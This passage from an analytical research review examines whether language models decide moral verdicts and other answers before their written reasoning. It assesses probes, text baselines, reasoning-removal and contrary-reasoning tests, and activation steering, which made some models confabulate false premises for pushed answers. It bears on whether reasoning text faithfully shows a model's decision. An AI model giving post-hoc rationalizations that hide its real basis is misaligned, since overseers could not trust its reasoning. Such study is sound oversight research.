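But the method may be partly to blame. A difference of averages gives each number in the vector a weight equal to the gap between the two groups, however much that number varies for unrelated reasons. Suppose one number differs by 10 between the "yes" and "no" averages but swings by 100 with the length of the question, while another differs by 1 and hardly varies otherwise. The probe will weight the first ten times as heavily, although the second distinguishes the verdicts more reliably. Logistic regression, which adjusts its weights to fit the training answers, can learn to use the second.

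Esakkiraja and colleagues used logistic regression on the same model, GPT-OSS 20B, and report strong prediction before the first reasoning token at both medium and high reasoning effort. They predicted whether the model would call a tool, not whether it would approve of an act. Evidently, a choice by GPT-OSS 20B can be read from its activations before it reasons. The two studies differ in both the task and the type of probe, so we can't tell which explains the difference in results. Running a logistic probe on the model's Social Chemistry verdicts would be an easy way to find out.

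### Tool choices

Esakkiraja and colleagues got their main results from two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They trained separate probes for nine positions in the text, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning ends, and tested them on two sets of tool-use questions. At the earliest position, the AUC was above 0.95 in three of the four pairings of model and question set and above 0.90 in the fourth. Some of that performance may be easy to achieve, since a prompt can come with no tools at all.

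The AUC dropped about 5 percent of the way into the reasoning, then climbed back to nearly 1 by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues take the dip as a sign that thinking introduces uncertainty. They may be right, but the choice may also have stayed the same while the probe read activations at a token where it wasn't stored. The last token before the reasoning plays the same role in every prompt, whereas the token 5 percent of the way in may be any word, and there is no particular reason for the model to store its choice there.

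They also compared the choice the probe detected before the reasoning with the one it detected at the end. The two matched in over 80 percent of cases. In the rest, either the model changed its choice or one of the probe's readings was wrong. The match rate is more modest than the AUC, but it is probably more informative about whether the decision comes before the reasoning.

### Exam questions, easy and hard

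In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They used two multiple-choice tests with four options per question. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that take several steps. At each point in the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways: using a probe, making the model answer right then, and having another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far.

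Ordinary linear probes failed here. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, the best one predicted the final answer 31.85 percent of the time, hardly better than a probe trained on random labels, which managed 28.24 percent. An attention probe reached 87.98 percent. Such a probe first forms a weighted average of the activations at all the tokens so far,

*z* = Σ *a*ₜ*x*ₜ, with weights *a*ₜ proportional to exp(*q* · *x*ₜ),

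and then applies a linear classifier to *z*. Training sets the vector *q*, which determines the tokens that get the most weight. All three percentages are averages over the whole course of the reasoning, so they don't tell us how a linear probe would do at the last token of the prompt, where it worked so well for Cox and colleagues. They do support the less dramatic reading of the dip in the tool-choice study, because they suggest that a model doesn't keep its answer on display at every token.

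On the recall questions, the probes and the forced answers were both highly accurate from the start, long before the model reading the text could identify the answer. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, or 41 percent, the probe gave one answer a probability of at least 90 percent at the beginning and never dropped below that. The same was true of 124 of 514 GPT-OSS 120B responses, or 24 percent. One DeepSeek-R1 example asks what the term "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's reading didn't change. On a question about Python syntax, the probe gave the highest probability to the answer that suits Python 2, and that probability rose until step 38, when the reasoning turned to the differences in Python 3 and both the reading and the answer changed.

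On the hard science questions, by contrast, Boppana and colleagues report that all three methods began near chance and improved gradually as the reasoning went on. "Near chance" may be a little strong. In their appendix, the probe and the forced answer were both wrong on about 40 percent of these questions at the start of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. At least one of them was therefore right on the other 60 percent, but two methods at the chance level of 25 percent could cover at most 50 percent between them. The probes had also been trained on MMLU-Redux and then applied to the science questions, which may have lowered their accuracy, although retraining on about 20 of those questions made almost no difference. The contrast between the two tests is still large, and it also appears in the forced answers, which don't depend on a probe.

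Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. Probes tended to read the answer earlier in larger versions of DeepSeek-R1. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe began near chance even on the recall questions. Yet in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which is just as small, a probe could read moral verdicts before reasoning began, with an AUC of 0.993. The most natural explanation is that these verdicts come early because everyday norms are easy even for a small model, not because of anything specific to moral judgment.

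### Forecasts, and why correctness is a different target

Forecasting is closer to moral judgment in one respect, because the model has no answer to look up when it responds. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied models trained by reinforcement learning to forecast news events from articles in the prompt. They ran a 32-billion-parameter model on each question ten times with free reasoning and ten times with an empty block of reasoning supplied, which forced it to answer immediately. The forced answer matched the most common answer after free reasoning on 67 percent of questions in the main test, and on 64 and 56 percent in two sets from a different news source.

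They conclude that reasoning mostly confirms and sharpens a forecast the model has already made. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points on the main test. Where the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4 percent of cases and led to the same wrong answer in 72 percent. But a third of the forecasts did change, and the comparison doesn't measure how often two batches of free runs would disagree with each other. A smaller, 8-billion-parameter model from the same family gave its own most common answer in only 30 to 66 percent of runs, depending on the temperature. Two batches of free runs would therefore also disagree on some questions, so some of the changed forecasts must be noise.

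Those figures come from forced answers. Sarfati and colleagues also trained a probe at the end of the prompt, on the smaller model. It predicted whether the forecast would turn out to be correct, not which forecast the model would make, so its AUC of about 0.76 isn't comparable to those figures.

A probe can predict whether a model will answer correctly by recognizing that a question is hard. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, gave Qwen3-8B 750 easy and 750 hard mathematics problems and found that a probe predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning. The model solved 85.1 percent of the easy problems and 32.1 percent of the hard ones. These rates imply that a classifier that used only the easy or hard label would have an AUC of 0.77. Within the two groups, the probe's AUC was 0.77 and 0.72, so it detected more than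 the label, but this is far from identifying the answer. Nobody could train such a probe on contested moral questions, because they have no agreed answer to count as correct.

### Asking another model to read the activations

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tried an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. The test question was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. You have to drive, since the car needs to be there, but Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs.

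Just before the answer appeared, the oracle read "walk" in 10 of the 16 runs that ended in "walk", compared with 17 percent of readings from unrelated prompts. It also read "walk" in 5 of the 6 runs that ended, correctly, in "drive", which would fit a leaning that reasoning overturns at the last moment. But at the start of the reply, the point that matters here, it read "walk" in only 6 of the 16. The oracle's accuracy also depended on how the question was asked. As a check, Jo had it read activations that included the answer itself. It got 11 of 16 right when asked to choose between walk and drive, but only 2 of 16 when asked what answer the model was going to give. With one question and so few runs, these results are at most a hint.

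### Full dilemmas

A limited search found no study that predicts a model's verdict on a full moral dilemma from its activations before it starts reasoning. Jo describes five studies that look for answers in activations ahead of time, but none of the descriptions mentions dilemmas.

Several papers address related but different questions. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trains linear probes to tell moral sentences from neutral ones, separately for themes such as care, fairness and loyalty. Those probes detect what a sentence is about, not a verdict. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* uses trolley dilemmas (one life against five) but examines which ethics-related neurons become active. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) is about the course of moral reasoning, and *Disambiguating Moral Circuits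 and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examines whether the components that change an answer respond to moral content, to normative judgment in general or to a cue word.

Anyone probing dilemmas would have to expect lower scores, whichever view is right. The Reddit quarrels that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used produced different verdicts from one run to the next, but the activations at the end of the prompt are the same in every run. If a model answered "acceptable" in 80 percent of runs on each dilemma in one half of a set and in 20 percent on each dilemma in the other half, a probe that separated the halves perfectly would have an AUC of only 0.80 when tested on one run of each dilemma. The shortfall would show that the prompt had not fixed the verdict, but it would be the same whether the verdicts varied because of good arguments in the reasoning or a chance choice of opening word.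 A better test would be to run each dilemma many times and check whether the probe predicts the share of runs that reach each verdict.

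## Whether the probe finds a decision or only the content of the question

Most people would approve of "keeping things clean" as soon as they read the words. A probe that detected only pleasant content would rank this item near the "yes" end, and it might rank many other Social Chemistry items correctly too, even if the model had decided nothing. Cox and colleagues' probes predicted moral verdicts almost perfectly before the reasoning began, but they may have detected what the questions were about rather than a verdict. Cox and colleagues report no text baseline, so we don't know how well the wording alone would have predicted the answers.

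### How much the question gives away

Even full dilemmas can have predictable verdicts. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) put six classic dilemmas to 13 models. They asked the models to respond directly, to reason step by step first, or to respond as a moral philosopher. The models nearly always chose an action that broke a rule in the trolley problem, a case of stolen food and a case of a broken promise. They nearly always followed the rule when a doctor had to decide whether to tell the truth. Their choices were more mixed in only two dilemmas, an overloaded lifeboat and the case of Heinz, who considers stealing a drug to save his wife. Kasat and colleagues conclude that the dilemma, not the model, drives the choice.

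Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 percent of choices go the same way on each of the four one-sided dilemmas and 70 percent on each of the other two. Someone who always guessed the usual choice for each dilemma would then be right (4 × 95 + 2 × 70) / 6 ≈ 87 percent of the time, without access to a model. A probe trained and tested on these six dilemmas could match that accuracy just by detecting which dilemma was in the prompt.

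The model computes its activations at the end of the prompt from the prompt itself, so anyone with the same text, the model's weights and enough computing power could work out whatever the probe detects. Comparing the probe with a text baseline therefore tests how much processing the model has already done. If a simple classifier can't predict the verdict from the words but a simple probe can predict it from the activations, the model has turned the words into something closer to a verdict.

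### Baselines, matched items and new kinds of question

A common text baseline counts the words in each question and gives more weight to rare ones:

weight of word *w* in text *d* = (count of *w* in *d*) × log(*N* / *n*(*w*)),

where *N* is the number of texts and *n*(*w*) the number that contain *w*. Researchers call this weighting TF-IDF. A logistic regression then learns which words go with which verdict. It would soon learn that "clean" goes with "yes", but it would have more trouble with "telling on people", because none of those three words is good or bad by itself. A probe could beat this baseline just because the model understands the phrase, before it has judged anything. A tougher baseline would be the answers of a different language model, which also understands the phrase. If they predicted the verdicts as well as the probe did, the probe might have found no more than a common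 understanding of the act.

Researchers can also match the wording of the questions. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, a study of 14 models, has 227 pairs of phrases that differ in one to three tokens, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Five annotators, who did not know which category each pair belonged to, confirmed which version was better. A probe can't use topic, length or sentence form to tell the two versions apart, but it can still use the word that differs, since "mocking" sounds bad in almost any sentence. Another pair, "Verifying a surprising statistic before citing it" and "Trusting a surprising statistic before citing it", is harder to judge by its words, because trusting is usually good but here it is the mistake. A moral pair of this kind might be "reading your own diary aloud"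 and "reading your sister's diary aloud". Neither "own" nor "sister's" is pleasant or unpleasant by itself, so the model has to combine it with the rest of the phrase to judge the act.

A probe could also detect the kind of reason behind a verdict rather than the verdict itself. If most of the condemned acts in a set broke a rule and most of the approved ones had good consequences, a probe could succeed by detecting talk of rules. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) avoids this by pairing each style of reasoning with both approval and disapproval. In three instruction-tuned models, it finds one direction in the activations for the style and another for the judgment. Each correlates above 0.85 with its own property and below 0.06 with the other. The judgment direction could still reflect pleasant content, because this design doesn't separate approved acts from pleasant ones.

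A probe that detects approval in general should also work on kinds of question it wasn't trained on. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes on one section of the ETHICS benchmark at a time and tested them on the others. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on everyday moral judgments scored close to chance on questions of justice, though its predictions were still highly confident. Probes trained on duties partly worked on questions about character. Later checks showed that the probes depended partly on surface features of the benchmark's templates. The failure on justice shows that a high score on one set of moral questions can come from something specific to that set. It doesn't show that the model had no verdict, because these probes predicted the benchmark's labels, not the model's own verdicts.

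### The limit that sampling sets

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a prompt in 70 percent of runs. The activations at the end of the prompt are the same in every run, so a probe that reads them has to predict the same verdict each time and can be right in at most 70 percent of runs.

For a set of *N* prompts, where *p*ᵢ is the chance of "yes" on prompt *i*, the highest possible accuracy is

ceiling = (1/*N*) Σ max(*p*ᵢ, 1 − *p*ᵢ).

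If a model always gives the same verdict on 60 percent of the prompts and splits 70 to 30 on the others, the ceiling on the probe's accuracy is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88 percent. A probe that scores 88 percent predicts the verdict as well as is possible before the reasoning begins. The remaining 12 points are due to chance during generation.

Researchers have to run each prompt many times to find the ceiling. With *n* runs, the standard error of an estimated *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which for a true 70 percent is about 14 points after 10 runs and under 5 after 100. Using few runs also makes verdicts look more settled than they are. When two answers are equally likely, the more common one will on average make up about 62 percent of ten runs, because ten runs usually don't split evenly.

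Repeated runs keep the content of the question fixed, so if the verdict changes from run to run, neither the content nor an early decision can have determined it. If all the runs agree, we need the other controls to tell the two apart, because pleasant content and a finished decision would both be present every time.

Xu and colleagues used repeated sampling to test whether activations show how unsettled a verdict is. They scored each scenario for conflict between a probe trained on duties and one trained on consequences:

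*C* = |*p*(duty) − *p*(consequences)| × min(*c*(duty), *c*(consequences)),

where each *p* is the probability that a probe gives to "yes" and its confidence is *c* = 2|*p* − 0.5|. If the duty probe gives 0.9 and the consequences probe 0.2, then *C* = 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. They sampled ten responses to each prompt, and the choices varied more on high-conflict scenarios than on low-conflict ones. The activations may therefore contain information about how open the verdict is, although Xu and colleagues accept that both measures could simply respond to how hard the scenario is.

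### A well-controlled test: to speak or stay silent

Few probing studies apply these controls together. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) applies most of them, though to a decision that isn't moral. An assistant follows a conversation between several people and decides whether to speak now or stay silent. It might speak, for example, if the group has accepted a wrong deadline. The main model, Qwen3-8B, can either reason first or answer immediately.

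Mendi and Bent compared their probes with a TF-IDF baseline and with probes trained on shuffled labels, which show how high a score overfitting alone can produce. They chose each probe's layer using only the training data and also tested the probes within one family of conversations at a time. The moments to speak came from reconstructed scenarios, but many of the silent moments came from ordinary background dialogue, so a probe could have appeared to detect a decision when it was only distinguishing the two sources. When they removed this difference, the signal before reasoning fell close to the TF-IDF baseline.

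| Version of Qwen3-8B | Where the probe reads | Probe AUC | Text baseline AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to decide immediately | End of the prompt | 0.997 | 0.621 |
| Reasons first | End of the prompt | 0.664 | 0.631 |
| Reasons first | 25, 50 and 75 percent of the way through the reasoning | 0.64 to 0.68 | 0.631 |
| Reasons first | End of the reasoning | 0.976 | 0.631 |

The 0.997 comes from a version that Mendi and Bent trained to output the decision as its next token. The original model, when it had to answer immediately, spoke at 98.9 percent of the moments when it should have stayed silent. So the figure shows that a probe can find a decision at the end of the prompt when there is one, not that Qwen3-8B normally decides before reasoning. The probe's success here makes the weak result for the reasoning version more informative. In that version, the probe's lead over the text baseline,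 0.033, is no larger than the variation in the scores.

Random variation in the decisions probably doesn't explain the weak result either. In their first reinforcement-learning runs, Mendi and Bent sampled eight responses to each prompt, and on about 15 prompts out of 16 all eight earned the same reward. When the reward depends only on whether the decision is correct, equal rewards mean equal decisions. Those were training prompts, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the prompt usually determined the decision even though a probe could not detect it there. If so, the model still has to work out the decision, as it would the answer to a long multiplication.

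Before the reasoning began, the activations did contain information about the kind of help the conversation called for. Another probe classified that help into one of five kinds, such as a factual correction or a definition. It scored 0.506 at the end of the prompt, where guessing would give 0.20 and shuffled labels gave about 0.29. By the end of the reasoning, its score had dropped to 0.335. So the model represented what the situation was about before a probe could find any decision on what to do. The content objection supposes that the same may happen with moral questions.

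Changing the reasoning gave similar results. Mendi and Bent found that 27.7 percent of the decisions changed when they cut the reasoning off halfway, and 40.3 percent changed when they replaced it with neutral filler of the same length. The content of the reasoning therefore had some effect, since the first half preserved some decisions that filler didn't.

The high score at the end of the reasoning is weaker evidence, since the model may have already written its conclusion by then, and the probe may only be detecting those words. The trajectory through the reasoning comes from only 196 items. Mendi and Bent found a modest early signal beyond the text when they used complete conversations rather than three-line reconstructions, so they don't claim that the decision is always absent at the start. A probe trained on the short versions scored near chance on the complete ones, although in both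 versions the decision was much easier to decode after reasoning. Xu and colleagues' failed transfer to questions of justice may likewise mean only that the information lies in a different direction.

### What the moral probes contain

No comparable test exists for Social Chemistry, but Cox and colleagues checked which words their probes aligned with most closely. At its last layer, a model multiplies the activations by an output matrix to score every token. The researchers multiplied the probe by that matrix and listed the five highest-scoring tokens made up only of letters. They then reversed the probe and repeated the process to get the words for the "no" end.

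At the "no" end, Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave "unacceptable", "incompatible", "prohibited", "inappropriate" and "denied". For Qwen 2.5 7B, the list included "Bad", "inappropriate", "violates" and "violations". These words express a verdict rather than a topic such as dirt or family. Every prompt included the question of whether the action was appropriate, so that wording should largely cancel when the researchers subtract one group's average from the other's.

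At the "yes" end, Gemma 2 9B's list has "favorably", "blessed", "favourably", "benign" and "harmless", and Qwen 2.5 1.5B's includes "cheered" and "flourishing". Some of these words describe pleasant things as much as permitted ones. The lists are also very noisy. Gemma 2 9B's "no" list has one relevant English word, "unsuitable", among fragments such as "httphttps". The lists make it unlikely that the probes detect only particular topics, but they don't show whether the probes detect acceptability or pleasantness.

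A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. In *Decoded but Unused*, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied how the framing of an event changes a model's verdict on it. They found that a linear probe could read the framing in the pretrained model, but that the framing representation had no causal effect on the model's judgment. In the instruction-tuned version, the same representation did affect the judgment, and its alignment with the judgment was 8.4 times as large. They conclude that instruction tuning changes how the model reads out a framing it already represented.

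The pretrained model clearly contains information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. But Cox and colleagues' main results come from instruction-tuned models, the kind in which Konrad and colleagues found that the framing did matter, so the finding doesn't count against those results in particular. *Decoded but Unused* also covers only one small model, Gemma 3 4B. *Shingeki no Features* tested Gemma 3 4B on 40 dilemmas from the series *Attack on Titan*, told in a sympathetic, condemning or abstract way. Probes could identify the framing with up to 80 percent accuracy after a control for writing style, but steering along the average framing direction recovered less than 5 percent of the difference in judgment. Evidently, the activations can represent how a story is told largely separately from what the model concludes from it.

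The study of 14 models shows a more basic problem with labels. It selected features that separated moral prompts, which ended in "is morally", from neutral ones. Features are directions from a large dictionary that researchers train to describe activations. In Llama 3.2 1B, the 91 features from one layer had an average activation of 0.150 on the moral prompts and 0.001 on the neutral ones. When the researchers ended the neutral prompts in "morally", the average rose to 0.096. When they ended the moral prompts in "typically", it fell to 0.007. So these features mostly detected the last word. They responded to "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" almost as strongly as to a phrase about right and wrong.

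Cox and colleagues' probe can't have made this mistake, because their "yes" and "no" questions all end in the same words. It could still have found a general distinction between good and bad, and the 14-model study suggests that the models use one. Attention heads are the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, and the study identified ten in each model that strongly affect moral answers. These ten heads had the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on pairs about prudence, manners, taste or evidence (a ratio of 1.00). On phrases such as "The taste of ripe strawberries", their share was four times that of ten randomly chosen heads.

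These models completed sentences without reasoning, and the largest had 14 billion parameters. If larger chatbots work the same way, detecting pleasant content and judging an act are less distinct than the objection implies. A model might judge a simple act partly by the same process it uses to rate the strawberries.

### When a concept is enough for a verdict

Cox and colleagues anticipate part of the objection. They think a general concept such as "implausible" or "unacceptable" becomes active for a particular question, rather than a special signal for "my answer is A". They argue that if an observer can infer the answer from that concept, we can reasonably call it the pre-committed answer.

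*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* offers some support. Across 13 open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, it finds that the moral information the models use lies in a small shared set of directions for endorsement. Different moral systems have their own directions within that set, but one system's directions can partly substitute for another's. A model could apply such a general representation to an act directly, without a separate step for choosing an answer.

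An observer's ability to infer the answer is too weak a test, though, because an observer could also infer it from the word "clean", which isn't a verdict. To count as a verdict, the concept has to result from the model's judgment of this act in this context, and it has to affect the answer. The anachronism task makes it more plausible that the first condition is met. Probes predict those answers just as well before the reasoning, and the model can't use pleasantness to decide whether a soldier at Iwo Jima could have had an iPhone. It has to combine the object with the date. A classifier might still do well by learning that "iPhone" usually signals an anachronism, so this task needs a text baseline too.

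The reply is largely convincing for one-line norms, because once a model has classed "telling on people" as unacceptable, it has little left to decide. But the model's first impression and final verdict can differ when an act sounds bad but is right in context, such as cutting off a patient's leg to save her life. A useful test would be to train a probe on ordinary norms and then try it on acts like this one. If the probe's predictions matched the first impression instead of the final verdict, it would have found content. If they matched the verdict, the model would already have taken the context into account.

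In a real dilemma, several concepts may be active and may support different verdicts. In the Earl Grey case, a model could represent the man as both caring and overbearing before it writes a word. A probe could read both accurately even though the model had not yet settled which mattered more.

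## Whether the early state drives the verdict

Even if a probe finds a real verdict at the end of the prompt, the model may not use it. It might work out the answer again in its reasoning text and reach the same result. To learn what the answer depends on, researchers have to edit the reasoning text, or edit the activations and let the model write what follows, and see whether the answer changes. Cox and colleagues tried both on all four of their tasks, including the one-line moral norms of Social Chemistry.

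### Removing the reasoning

Tests that edit the reasoning text go back to Lanham and colleagues, who cut a model's reasoning short or added mistakes to it and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer was already fixed before the reasoning, cutting the text can't change it, so any change is evidence that the reasoning wasn't post hoc. They found that models used their reasoning much more on some tasks than on others, and they did not consider any single test conclusive evidence that the reasoning was faithful.

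In their removal test, Cox and colleagues replaced the model's reply with "... So, the best answer is:" and let the model finish. The table shows what percentage of answers this changed in the five instruction-tuned models, and what percentage contrary reasoning changed. Each model answered 50 questions per task.

| Task | Reasoning removed: range | Average | Contrary reasoning: range | Average |
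|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral norms | 0 to 2 | 0.8 | 10 to 38 | 18.4 |
| Logical deduction | 0 to 20 | 6.4 | 18 to 40 | 32.4 |
| Anachronisms | 2 to 14 | 7.2 | 52 to 78 | 68.0 |
| Sports | 10 to 52 | 24.0 | 16 to 54 | 35.6 |

On the moral task, removal changed 2 of 250 verdicts, with one change in Gemma 2 2B, one in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and none in the other three models. The models had generated their original answers with random sampling, so if their verdicts often varied from run to run, some of the new answers would have differed by chance. Almost none did, which suggests that these verdicts were stable as well as independent of the reasoning.

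Fifty questions is a small sample, though. If removal changes a share *p* of all such verdicts, the chance of seeing no change in 50 is

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰,

which is still about 4.5 percent when *p* is 0.06. A result of 0 out of 50 is therefore compatible with a true rate of nearly 6 percent. Pooling the five models brings the limit down to about 3 percent, if they are similar enough to pool.

A bigger concern is that Cox and colleagues tested only correct answers, which on this task means answers that agree with the Social Chemistry labels. For Qwen 2.5 7B, that leaves out 13.6 percent of verdicts, probably including many of the verdicts on acts people disagree about. If removing the reasoning changed half of the omitted verdicts and none of the others, the overall rate of changed verdicts would be 6.8 percent instead of zero.

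The row of dots can also change answers by itself. It changed 52 percent of Gemma 2 9B's answers about sports, but in a separate run without reasoning, the model got only 22.2 percent of the sports questions wrong. Even if it had answered all of those correctly with reasoning, they would make up only 25 percent of its correct answers. So over half of the changes probably came from the unusual prompt, not from the lack of reasoning. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the dots changed 32 percent of the sports answers, while an argument for the opposite conclusion changed 16 percent. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the model needed its reasoning, though an unchanged one is better evidence that it didn't. On the moral task, nearly all the answers were unchanged.

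### Replacing it with a contrary argument

Removing the reasoning tests whether the model needs it to reach the verdict, while substituting different reasoning tests whether that reasoning can change a verdict the model could have reached without it. The results of the two tests differ most on anachronisms, where the models could usually answer without reasoning but followed misleading reasoning when it was supplied.

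Cox and colleagues treat removal as the direct test of whether an answer forms early, and treat whether something can later override that answer as a separate question. Their approach is reasonable if "settled" means that the model has an answer ready. But if it means that nothing in the text would have changed the verdict, substitution is the more relevant test. By this second definition, 46 of the 250 moral verdicts were not settled, even though the questions were mostly easy.

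Cox and colleagues used GPT-5 to write the contrary reasoning. They told it to find the reasoning in the tested model's reply and stop before any remark about the final answer, since the tested model could otherwise have copied its answer from the text. GPT-5 then changed as little as possible, such as by adding a negation or swapping a word. It edited each model's reasoning separately to keep the result close to that model's own wording.

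A small edit of this kind is rarely a good argument. If a model had written that most people think keeping things clean is considerate, GPT-5 might change "considerate" to "inconsiderate". If the model still approves of keeping things clean, it has rejected a false, unsupported statement, which doesn't tell us how it would respond to a strong objection in a real dilemma. An edit might also fail to imply the opposite answer, and the unchanged verdict would then look like resistance.

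The models also differed more than their sizes would suggest. Contrary reasoning changed 19 of Qwen 2.5 3B's 50 moral verdicts, but only 6 in the smaller Qwen model and 7 in the larger one. With 50 questions each, the standard errors are between 4 and 7 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. All three models had almost the same probe AUC on this task, so how well a probe predicts a verdict is evidently a poor guide to how easily contrary text will change it.

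### Pushing the activations

Neither test changes the early state itself, so neither can establish whether that state causes the verdict. Cox and colleagues therefore turned to steering. They took the probe *w* from the layer where it predicted best. While the model wrote its reply, they added a multiple of *w* to the activations at that layer:

*x*ₜ′ = *x*ₜ + *αw*, for every token *t* after the prompt.

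A positive *α* pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". If the activations had only two numbers and the probe were (2, −1), a push of *α* = 2 would change (1, 3) to (5, 1). The cosine with the probe would rise from −0.14 to 0.79, so activations that had resembled those before a "no" would now resemble those before a "yes".

Cox and colleagues started from correct answers and pushed towards the opposite ones, so every flip made a right answer wrong. They increased the size of *α* in steps of 2, up to a planned maximum of 20.

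Any large change to a model's activations can garble its output, and a model that answers yes-or-no questions at random will flip half of its answers. As a control, Cox and colleagues therefore drew a random direction *r* for each question, with the same length as the probe and at right angles to it:

*r* · *w* = 0 and |*r*| = |*w*|.

If general damage explained the flips, a random push should cause about as many as a push along the probe. The random push did flip a fair number of answers, and its flip rate generally levelled off near 50 percent. But pushing along the probe flipped more in all five models and on all four tasks, including Social Chemistry. The gap was widest in the two largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, where the random push flipped fewer answers and the probe was no more effective than in the smaller models.

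The flip rates cover only replies with a readable answer. As the push got stronger, more replies lacked one, and most of the tests ended before *α* reached 20. Some of the replies that still counted were barely coherent. Qwen 2.5 3B normally answered no when asked whether "wishing that you were disabled" is appropriate. At *α* = 12, it wrote a rambling passage containing the non-word "choyevness" and answered yes. This counts as a flipped moral verdict, but it gives little evidence of how the model normally reaches one. Flips from weak pushes are better evidence because the model can still write normally.

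### Invented premises and conclusions that do not follow

One such flip was Qwen 2.5 1.5B's reply that equated "telling on people" with whistleblowing and called it commendable. It came from the weakest push Cox and colleagues used, *α* = 2.

Cox and colleagues classify this as confabulation, in which the model states a false premise that supports its answer. The conclusion would follow if telling on someone were the same as whistleblowing, but telling on someone usually means reporting a minor offence, whereas whistleblowing means reporting serious wrongdoing. In a clearer case from the sports task, a push made a model write that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, which made a sentence about him plausible.

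In the other pattern, called non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. When pushed towards "no" on a logic question, Gemma 2 2B correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and that papayas cost more. It then wrote that it was implausible that limes were the cheapest.

Cox and colleagues used another model, GPT-5-mini, to judge whether each steered reply contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed. When it judged 200 replies a second time, it gave 81.5 percent of them the same overall label. In the first round, it labelled 47 of the 200 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 5 as sound. The other 108 had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, which Cox and colleagues call hallucination. Over half of this sample, which mixed tasks and steering strengths, therefore showed general confusion instead of either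 predicted pattern. Hallucination became more common as the steering got stronger.

The labels are also harder to apply to moral questions. Messi is a footballer as a matter of fact, but whether telling on people resembles whistleblowing depends on who is telling whom about what, and some people would defend the comparison. The fault in the moral case might be better described as a one-sided reading of a vague phrase than as an invented fact. The judge was also told the "correct" answer and that the model had given the other one, which may have made it more likely to find a fault.

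At least three explanations of the flip predict the same reply. On the rationalization view, steering changed the verdict and the model then found a reason for it. Steering may instead have changed how the model read the question. If it made "telling on people" resemble reporting a crime, the model could have reached its verdict from that reading as it normally would. Or steering may have just made approving words more likely, since the words closest to the "yes" end of this model's moral probe include "flourishing" and "cheered". Once the model had written "commendable", a final "no" would have contradicted its own text.

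### The problem with steering every token

Cox and colleagues added the vector at every token after the prompt, including the tokens of the answer. They may therefore have changed the answer without affecting anything the model had decided beforehand. The effect on the final log-odds has three possible parts:

total shift = shift through the words + shift through earlier activations + shift at the answer.

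The push can change the words the model writes, which then support a different verdict. Even if the words stay the same, the model's answer also depends on its activations at earlier tokens, which the push has altered. The push is also still applied when the model produces its answer. Suppose a model gives "not acceptable" a probability of 90 percent after reasoning, so its log-odds for "acceptable" are about −2.2. A push that adds 3 at the answer alone would raise them to 0.8, or 69 percent "acceptable", flipping the verdict even if the early state had played no part in it.

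Cox and colleagues recorded the early state at the colon that ends the prompt but began steering at the next token, so they never changed the early state itself. They showed that a direction found in the early state can influence the answer when added during the reply. It doesn't follow that the model normally carries its verdict forward along that direction.

The experiment rules out the simplest version of this objection, that the vector only made one letter more likely. The letter that meant "yes" varied from question to question, so such a vector would have moved verdicts toward "yes" on some questions and "no" on others. The vector must instead have acted on something closer to "acceptable", which the model then matched to the right letter. But the vector could have had this effect just before the answer.

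Cox and colleagues defend their interpretation by pointing to non-entailment, where the final answer doesn't follow from the written reasoning. They argue that if steering worked by changing the reasoning text, the text should change to support the new answer. In some replies, the text stays largely correct and only the conclusion changes, so they infer that the answer reaches the output by a path that bypasses the written reasoning.

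Non-entailment, where the answer doesn't follow from the written reasoning, is good evidence against the idea that steering works only through the words. But a direct push at the answer would also bypass the written reasoning, so non-entailment is also what we would expect if the objection were right. Confabulation shows that the push can change the reasoning to suit the new answer, since general damage to the model is unlikely to produce an error as helpful to that answer as calling Messi a basketball player. But the push was present while the model wrote those words, so the error may not reflect how an early verdict normally shapes the reasoning.

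A more precise test would steer only at the colon. If the verdict still flipped, the change must have started in the early state. Researchers could also take the steered text about whistleblowing, stop steering and let the model finish. A "yes" would show that the text alone was enough to produce the verdict, while a "no" would show that the verdict had needed continued steering.

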